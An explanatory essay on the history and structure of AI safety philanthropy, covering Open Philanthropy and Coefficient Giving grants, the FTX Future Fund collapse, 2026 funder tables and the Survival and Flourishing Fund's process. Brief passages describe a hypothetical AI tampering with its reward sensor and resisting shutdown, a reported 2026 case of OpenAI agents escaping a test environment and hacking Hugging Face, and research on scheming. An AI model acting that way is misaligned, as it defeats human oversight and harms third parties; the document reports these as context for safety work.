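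Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy Project contributed $1,186,000 of this money. GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had created the project to look for giving opportunities that GiveWell's strict standards of evidence ruled out. Open Philanthropy explained that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, partly because of a condition on Musk's gift. The charity running the competition had to spend his money in equal amounts over three years, so it could not use its whole budget if it chose any projects that lasted only one or two. Open Philanthropy's staff also wanted academics to feel that applying had been worthwhile, since this was the first competition of its kind and they hoped the applicants would return.

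One disappointment was that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all the AI systems that now worry people, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy thought this might be partly because the organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, and some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn.

### Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority

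Musk's gift made Karnofsky wonder whether the problem was still neglected, since the arguments that had convinced him might be convincing other donors too. He hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI, to survey the field. During 2015, he also came to expect powerful AI much sooner than he had before. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that these risks would be a major priority that year.

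He argued for it on the movement's three usual criteria. On importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would bring about a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a technology could be catastrophic if somebody misused it or it caused a major accident. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would take precautions, but the stakes were so high that even a small probability made the risk important.

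When Karnofsky assessed how neglected AI safety was, he found a few small organisations, most of them connected to effective altruism, and very few mainstream researchers. Musk had moved on to OpenAI, which was then a new non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on Musk's scale.

Tractability had always been his biggest reservation, because research on current AI systems might be useless if future ones are completely different. He worried less about this once he thought powerful AI might be only 20 years away and had seen some concrete problems. One involved systems that learn by maximising a reward signal, as DeepMind's program did with its score in Atari games. A more capable system might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to switch it off or repair it. It might look perfectly safe in testing,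 because it would not yet have the knowledge or opportunity to do this. Researchers could start work on that problem straight away. Even if their research came to nothing, the grants would have trained people who might be useful later.

Karnofsky was also afraid of doing harm. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, and that funding people to talk about the dangers might lead to such regulation.

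The large grants soon followed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. This was its biggest AI grant up to then and brought its total for the cause to about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, which Karnofsky had advised people not to fund five years earlier. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records two other new sources of money that year: a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Tallinn paid for, and donations to MIRI from several people who had got rich from cryptocurrency.

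Open Philanthropy made an even larger grant in January 2019, committing $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency and had worked for years in global health. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that national security officials often cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, since superiority does nothing to prevent accidents and pursuing it could start an arms race. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed advisers would help officials see this before governments had to make big decisions about AI. It also acknowledged that the grant might be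 premature, and that a think tank on AI and security might prompt regulation too early. Two further grants in 2021 brought the total for CSET to about $102 million.

### How much money the field had

These estimates come from different people who counted different things, so they show the growth of the field only roughly.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations working on existential risk from AI |
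| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same, with the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9 million to $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donations by effective altruists only |
| 2022 | About $115 million | Grants by the four main funds only |

For the first four rows, the Centre for Effective Altruism added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It also estimated how much time company researchers spent on the problem and priced each full-time researcher at $300,000. The figures therefore rise when someone leaves a poorly paid job at a charity for DeepMind, even if they keep doing the same work. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, including a guess of $1 million for an organisation that ran workshops on rationality. Later writers usually cite the forecast as about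 $9 million.

The 2019 figure of $40 million comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Open Philanthropy often pays for several years at once, so the estimate uses its average annual giving from 2017 to 2019 and adds a guess for smaller donors. The grants to OpenAI and CSET total $85 million, or about $28 million a year over those three years, so they probably make up most of the $40 million.

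The most committed effective altruists moved towards AI faster than the movement's donations did. AI received 10% of the $416 million that effective altruists gave in 2019, and global health received 44%. Among the most committed members, however, 18% worked on AI and 6% on global poverty. At a 2020 meeting of leading effective altruists, those who answered a survey wanted AI to get 28% of the movement's money and labour combined, about twice its share at the time.

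The total for 2022 is the sum of the grants that the main funds published. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, a fund backed mostly by Tallinn gave $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, gave about $5 million. The remaining $32 million or so came from a fund that collapsed before it was a year old. The total excludes what companies spent on their own safety teams, which may have been around $32 million a year by 2023. That figure is mostly guesswork, since it multiplies an estimate of each team's size by an estimate of what each person cost.

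### The Future Fund and the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when MacAskill suggested that he could do a lot of good by taking a well-paid job and giving the money away. He went into finance, started a trading firm called Alameda Research and in 2019 founded FTX, which became one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. He said he would give away 99% of what he made.

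In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve the long-term future. Beckstead, whose dissertation had helped make the case for longtermism, left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. *Inside effective altruism*, published in MIT Technology Review a few weeks before FTX collapsed, reported that Bankman-Fried was talking about as much as $1 billion across all his giving by the end of 2022.

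The fund worked unusually fast. It funded about 4% of the applicants to its open call, and it gave many other people budgets to hand out as they saw fit. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which roughly $20 million was for AI safety. Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on the theory of alignment, and $250,000 went towards a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people. Most of the fund's money went elsewhere, including to pandemic prevention, economic research and the effective altruism movement itself. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that its views about AI were badly wrong.

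Much of the fortune behind these grants did not exist. Bankman-Fried had secretly let Alameda take billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits, which he spent on investments, loans, property and political donations. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets was a token that FTX had created. A rival exchange said it would sell its holdings, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within days FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

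Beckstead and the rest of the staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises. Others had received their money but were afraid to spend it. Even a charity that had acted in good faith might have to return a grant, because American bankruptcy law generally allows an estate to recover payments that a failed company made in its last 90 days, and gifts going back two years or more if the company was already insolvent.

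Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, decided to return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. These repayments were a very small part of what the FTX estate collected. The estate raised far more by selling FTX's investments, including a large stake in Anthropic. Customers eventually got back the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy.

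People working on AI safety mainly lost money they had been counting on. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from October 2023, estimated that expected longtermist funding had fallen by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants, but it also temporarily paused most new longtermist commitments and raised its standards, because many more projects were now competing for its money. A year after the collapse, the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for building the movement were together short of about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy's own AI safety teams had enough money but too few staff to give it away. The shortage was therefore worst for independent researchers and small projects. Large organisations could still turn to Open Philanthropy, which had made a total of $330 million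 in AI grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

The damage to the movement's reputation was more serious. Bankman-Fried had been its most famous donor, and he had justified getting rich as a way to give more away. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at the trial that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fit with his utilitarian ethics. In an interview before the collapse, he had said he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep taking it, which would almost certainly end in the world's destruction.

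MacAskill replied that effective altruists had always warned against doing harm for the greater good, and that he had done so in his own book. This is true, but several of the movement's leaders had reason to be wary of Bankman-Fried before they took his money. In 2018 about half of Alameda's staff, many of them effective altruists, had quit over how he ran the firm, and some had told leading figures in the movement that he was reckless and dishonest. There is no good evidence that those leaders knew about the fraud. In a survey of effective altruists that winter, nearly a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leadership or its public figures.

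## Who pays for AI safety work now?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna still supply more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Most of it goes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Other donors have arrived or quickly increased their giving, so Coefficient's share of the total is falling even though it spends far more than before.

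### The funders and their money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the most complete figures on AI safety funding. They are given in millions of dollars and are often best guesses from public information. Manifund runs a website where people can fund projects in public, and is itself one of the smaller funders.

| Funder | Source of the money | Tie to effective altruism | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
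|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune | Strong; grew out of GiveWell | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | Strong | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Its own assets | Founders came from the movement | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | None apparent | No figure | 100 |
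| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype), joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Loose; closer to the rationalists | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | Loose; closer to the rationalists | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | None apparent | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's Google fortune | None | 10 | 20 |
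| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and other donors | Came from the movement | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | None apparent | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its website | Loose | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations from the public | Strong; part of EA Funds | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 566 | 1,852 |

Grant sizes vary widely. BlueDot, which mainly trains people for the field, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed the debate method. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

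The OpenAI Foundation is the only newcomer that could match this. It is a non-profit whose shares in OpenAI were worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The $40.5 million went to 208 community groups for things like AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, so Manifund counts none of it as AI safety funding. The Foundation has since chosen another 163 community groups to share $50 million, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

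The Foundation funds AI safety through a programme called AI resilience, which the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. One of its four areas is keeping AI models under human control. The others are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation had not published a list of these grants by November, so Manifund's figure of $250 million is a guess, and an unknown part of it will pay for AI safety in the narrow sense.

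Some of the other figures are also uncertain. An earlier posting of the bulletin, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), put Longview's 2026 total at $350 million. Manifund now puts it at $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. The 2025 total may be a little low, because Astralis spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months and Manifund could not tell how much of that fell in 2025.

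### How much depends on one donor

According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided 72% of AI safety funding in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) and will provide 54% in 2026 ($1 billion of $1.85 billion). These percentages depend on which funding one counts.

The $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's fund for AI work and $85 million from its fund for work on global catastrophic risks more generally. Some of the work supported by the second fund has little to do with AI. Counting only the AI fund lowers Coefficient's share.

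Coefficient's total is probably higher than the $409 million figure, which Manifund took from Coefficient's incomplete public database. The database omits the $160 million for Resolution and a recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. The database lists only 189 grants that year from the fund that covers all of Coefficient's AI teams.

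The $1 billion for 2026 now appears to be for AI alone. An earlier job advertisement from Coefficient Giving gave about the same figure for AI and biosecurity together, but by September it was counting biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. The $1 billion is the amount promised to grantees, who will spend some of it after 2026. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

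Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 to last three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The known overlaps are small compared with $1.85 billion.

More importantly, the same donors finance several funds. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, Tallinn funded $34 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new scheme from the organisation that runs LessWrong, and Moskovitz tentatively planned to put about $5 million into its first round. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures. Adding Moskovitz's gifts to that figure brings the couple's share to 56%.

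| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Coefficient in 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% |
| Coefficient in 2025, using its own total for AI ($351 million) | 69% |
| Coefficient in 2025, AI fund only ($324 million) | 67% |
| Coefficient in 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% |
| Coefficient in 2026, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation | 62% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna in 2026, through all funds | 56% |

These corrections make little difference. One couple provided roughly two thirds of the money in 2025 and will probably provide more than half in 2026. The decline in their share depends heavily on a foundation that has not yet said whom it is funding.

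An organisation with many funders can still depend on Moskovitz and Tuna. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, raised over $30 million in 2025 from what it called a diverse group of organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal ones: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a fund supported by AI companies, and CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient, and their money also built CSET through grants from Open Philanthropy.

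Muehlhauser acknowledged that money from sources other than Coefficient is scarcer. He said this is one reason good organisations may be short of funds even when Coefficient would happily pay them more, because they want some of their income from those sources.

### Governments and AI companies

Philanthropists now pay for some work that one might expect a regulator to do. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, Redwood and METR, to investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with two METR researchers. Coefficient had given Redwood a $36 million grant in November 2025.

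Berger defended this arrangement in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said governments move too slowly to do the job, companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and the government institutes set up to study AI safety have had trouble keeping staff. He also hoped regulators would later hire some of the people philanthropists are training now.

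Public spending is hard to add up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a research fund called the Alignment Project worth over £27 million, but only part of that is public money. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study how to understand and control AI systems. An award in its current round is about $1.5 million for one year, so the money for Resolution would cover more than a hundred such awards.

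These figures leave out what the government institutes spend on their own staff and computers. There is no reliable total for government spending on AI safety, and any total would depend on how much ordinary defence and cybersecurity research it included.

The biggest gap in the accounts is what companies spend on their own safety teams. No reliable figure has replaced the rough estimate of $32 million a year from 2023, and the true amount is almost certainly much higher now. According to Berger's letter, people working on safety at the large AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, a team of 100 would cost $200 million before computing costs, which is as much as Longview hoped to direct to the whole field in 2026. A handful of such teams would rival Coefficient's AI budget. There is also no agreed line between safety research and ordinary product development,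 since training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Coefficient's 54% is a share of grants only, so its share of all AI safety spending could be far smaller.

Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to see. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has offered $5 million. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million for safety research. The forum has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down.

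The $1.85 billion that all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026 is tiny compared with the cost of building AI. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in its financial year ending that June. At that rate, it would spend $1.85 billion in about eight and a half days. Those data centres run customers' software as well as training new models, so the $80 billion doesn't measure AI development alone.

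### Have the older causes lost money?

Funding for global health has so far grown too. In December 2025 Coefficient promised $175 million for the following year to the charities that GiveWell recommends. In July 2026 it raised the amount to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, using money from all its donors, and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). GiveWell had already committed over $400 million by mid-2026, before Coefficient's announcement, so some of the new money may not reach charities until 2027.

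Both causes could grow because the donors got richer. The assets available to Good Ventures rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and the foundation wanted to give them away faster.

Expectations about AI also pushed global health spending up. Coefficient thinks new donors, many of them with shares in AI companies, will soon give much more to global health, and it wants charities to expand in time to use the money. It also thinks AI could make the world much richer if nothing goes badly wrong. Poor countries would then need less help later, so a dollar given now would do more good. To spend faster, Coefficient has raised the most it will pay in health grants to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100.

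But AI has taken a larger share of the budget. Coefficient gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. Its own totals for AI imply that AI received about a quarter of its giving in 2024 and about a third in 2025. For 2026, its commitments to AI, GiveWell and biosecurity add up to at least $2.15 billion, with almost half going to AI and most of the rest to GiveWell. Smith reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, which is less than these three commitments combined, so the organisation must be rounding or counting some of them in other years. Including grants for farm animals, science and housing would lower AI's share by at least a few percentage points. Coefficient says its giving for farm animals is also growing significantly, but its announcements do not give a total.

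The change since 2019 is larger still. That year effective altruists as a whole gave more than four times as much to global health as to AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, is giving the two about the same amount, and only because of an increase in global health funding that it calls a "one-off surge". If GiveWell's allocation had stayed at $175 million, AI would have received nearly six times as much. Coefficient wrote in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it expects to keep up the faster pace in global health through 2027. It is relying on other donors to take over after that, and accepts that they may not.

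We also can't tell from rising totals what the donors would otherwise have done with the AI money. Berger wrote that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. Tuna, who spent most of her time on global health for years, said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she had come to share her colleagues' urgency about AI, and that global health felt no less urgent to her as a result. Without AI, she and Moskovitz might well have spent more on malaria. So AI funding has not reduced what the older causes receive, but they would probably have received more without it.

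Coefficient has begun to invest in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. To avoid having a financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect, by default it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares may turn out to be worth much less.

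## How do the funders and the community shape what gets researched?

Because a few donors supply most of the grants, their advisers have a lot of influence over which research gets done. These donors also pay for many of the courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Newcomers read the same forums and apply to the same funders, so the ideas of a fairly small community can spread without anybody planning it.

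### How Coefficient Giving finds projects

Coefficient's staff mostly decide what work the field is missing and look for someone to do it, rather than waiting for applications. By Manifund's count, 43 people work on Coefficient's AI teams, so the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 comes to about $23 million per person. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that such grantmakers also create new projects by recruiting founders for them.

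Funders can approve grants very quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to Coefficient, the first conversation about it took place 12 days before the approval.

Coefficient also publishes open calls. In early 2025, when it was still Open Philanthropy, it announced in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* that it planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical research over five months. The call listed 21 topics, including testing whether AI models can hide dangerous behaviour. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explained that applicants would first send in 300 words. Staff assessed applications as they arrived, aimed to reply within two weeks, and invited strong applicants to write a full proposal.

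Researchers can see from a funder's list of topics which ideas are likely to win money. At least seven of the 21 topics in Open Philanthropy's guide (2025) involved looking inside AI models or building models that are easier to look inside. Another topic was "new moonshots", which left some room for ideas the staff hadn't thought of. *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* summarised a separate call for work on AI policy, in which staff would judge how the project was supposed to achieve its aim, the applicants' record and judgement, the risks, the cost-effectiveness and the scale.

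In September 2026 Coefficient Giving started looking for founders as well as researchers. Its *Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had almost nothing similar until recently. The project offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation that is ready to grow, and it lists organisations that Coefficient would like somebody to start.

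Searching this way finds what the staff already know they want. EA Funds, which runs several small funds for donors in the movement, argued in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that open applications also turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for". That is a fair point, but the new fund expects to give away less than half a percent of what Coefficient is committing in 2026.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

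Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to avoid giving one group of staff so much power. It asks several evaluators what they would fund, and the donors then decide how much weight to give each evaluator's recommendations.

Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund go first to about 40 people it calls Speculators, each of whom has $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. A grant from one of them guarantees the applicant a place in the yearly round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications it has evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculator grant.

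Twelve evaluators then review the applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each grant size. An evaluator might think that the first $200,000 would save a laboratory from closing, that the next $500,000 would be moderately useful, and that anything beyond that would be wasted. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money. Software combines the curves to calculate the grants, which the donor can then adjust.

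In 2025, for example, three groups of evaluators, which the fund calls tracks, assessed MIRI's application: a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three especially interested in preventing concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track of three interested in helping the disempowered. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Main Track's choices gave MIRI $46,000, the Freedom Track's gave it $1,561,000 and the Fairness Track's gave it nothing, for a total of $1,607,000. Speculators had already promised MIRI $215,000 of this. The remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if MIRI raised money from other donors.

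MIRI might have received very little under a majority vote. But Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the six Main Track evaluators, so the low figure from that track may partly reflect recusals over a conflict of interest.

A few enthusiastic evaluators can therefore direct a lot of money if the donors trust them. This happened on a much larger scale in the main round of 2026.

| Whose choices | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended |
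|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| A simulated average of all evaluators | None | No estimate | $10.4 million |

Three evaluators' choices accounted for almost half the money, nearly eight times the maximum the fund had expected. With three other evaluators, the round could have supported quite different research. The fund brings in new evaluators every year, which gives rejected applicants another chance. But it gives those applicants no feedback and generally does not track what grantees do afterwards (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so it has no obvious way to find out which evaluators chose well.

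### The 2026 dispute

Before the donors decided, one of that year's evaluators harshly criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The organisers had said the job would take 30 hours, but it took far more. They asked evaluators to spend one hour rating their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The critic read no application in full, and thought that several colleagues' curves did not match their opinions. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. Applicants waited five months for an answer.

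Another evaluator from the round agreed with all of this. The organisers replied that they had received about 80 more proposals than the year before, that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50, and that Speculators had approved over $8 million in fast grants that spring. The critic also thought the final grants were moderately good and probably achieved over half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget.

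The more serious dispute was about who could block a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, had introduced rules limiting funding for advocacy projects, which the critic said caused confusion and wasted evaluators' time. The company also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. In its early messages, it said the panel could approve or veto the grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the panel only gives advice and that the earlier description was a mistake, for which the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility.

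The company can refuse to handle a grant and has done so. Ashkie acknowledged in September that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. The company says it does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund also withdrew a recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it said were contrary to its values.

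Although a company is entitled to refuse work it thinks harmful, the panel is harder to defend. Its members know the field well, but they may also compete for money with the people they judge. Four members have agreed to be named, and three of those were recommended for grants in 2025: FAR.AI for $919,000, the Foundation for American Innovation for $777,000 and the Center for AI Safety for $289,000. The company also keeps each member's answers private, so applicants cannot reply to them.

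The critic hoped that Lightcone Commons would do better. It uses a similar method and may be quicker, since it aims to hold a round every month. But its 15 confirmed evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander, so it may not bring in many new points of view.

### How people enter the field

Many researchers first hear about AI safety through career advice or a student group. In 2025, 80,000 Hours made advanced AI the main focus of its advice. University groups hold reading courses and introduce students to people already in the field. Coefficient has an open call for applications to fund groups, mentoring programmes, events and career advice.

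BlueDot Impact helps people at every step from taking an introductory course to moving into the field and starting an organisation. It began in 2022 by running courses and now also pays people to change careers. Its career grants go up to $200,000 and usually start at $20,000, and applicants wait 12 days on average for a decision. In September 2026 Coefficient closed its own programme for people changing careers and sent applicants to BlueDot instead. BlueDot also gives money to new projects and introduces their founders to larger funders, including Coefficient and Longview.

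MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs early-career people with experienced researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient.

Nobody keeps a reliable count of how many people enter the field each year. Halcyon Futures, which starts new organisations, says it has supported 200 career changes. BlueDot's grants are a poor measure because many were small sums for projects and did not bring anyone into a new job. The best evidence of growth is still the movement's own rough estimates, which rose from a couple of hundred researchers to a few thousand.

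Recruitment can also become an end in itself. *Now What?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the tempting argument that anyone who persuades two similar people to join the field has doubled their impact. If everybody acted on that argument, nobody would do the research.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

The most detailed academic study of these habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, published it in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the community together. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examined four places where the community recruits people or produces knowledge.

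Ahmed and colleagues group online forums and career advice together. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that other forum members have posted. Ahmed and colleagues say that many real people have taken a similar path.

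They also studied AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. These practices strengthen one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near makes a career in safety look urgent, and the people who take it up go on to write papers and more forecasts. A prize can bring in outsiders, but the people who set it choose the question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is currently offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect each other's security.

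Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into what they call an epistemic community, with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. They expected its ideas to keep influencing the public debate about AI because its members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. They found that its influence had survived the collapse of FTX and much public criticism. At a Stanford workshop reported by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed argued that the community's shared ideology had made its efforts to build the field "enviably effective".

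The study convincingly explains how people in the field come to agree, but it does not show that they are wrong and was not meant to. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe this community in depth and did not examine others, so we can't tell from their work how unusual it is. Economists, for example, also train their own students, cite each other and award prizes.

### Is the field too insular?

Transformer reports that a small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds much of the field's training, and that researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another. These ties help information spread quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to hire somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. But close ties also make it easier for a whole group to make the same mistake.

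Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may be an example of the community's influence. In one paper, Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute and his colleagues compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers who badly wanted the apes to succeed read too much into their behaviour. They note that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the studies that report scheming, and warn that people who fear rogue AI may be too ready to see scheming. But they take the risk seriously and want better experiments.

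*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main result, although nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone and did not code ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. The result suggests that outside checks are rare in alignment research, but not that insularity is the cause.

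Researchers reply that nobody else would have supported them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics thought alignment was "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American government agencies had little interest in the subject, and universities could not afford the computers needed to train the largest models.

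This is a good answer for the field's first fifteen years or so. It is weaker now that DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund this research at universities, and Saphra says students are very keen on it.

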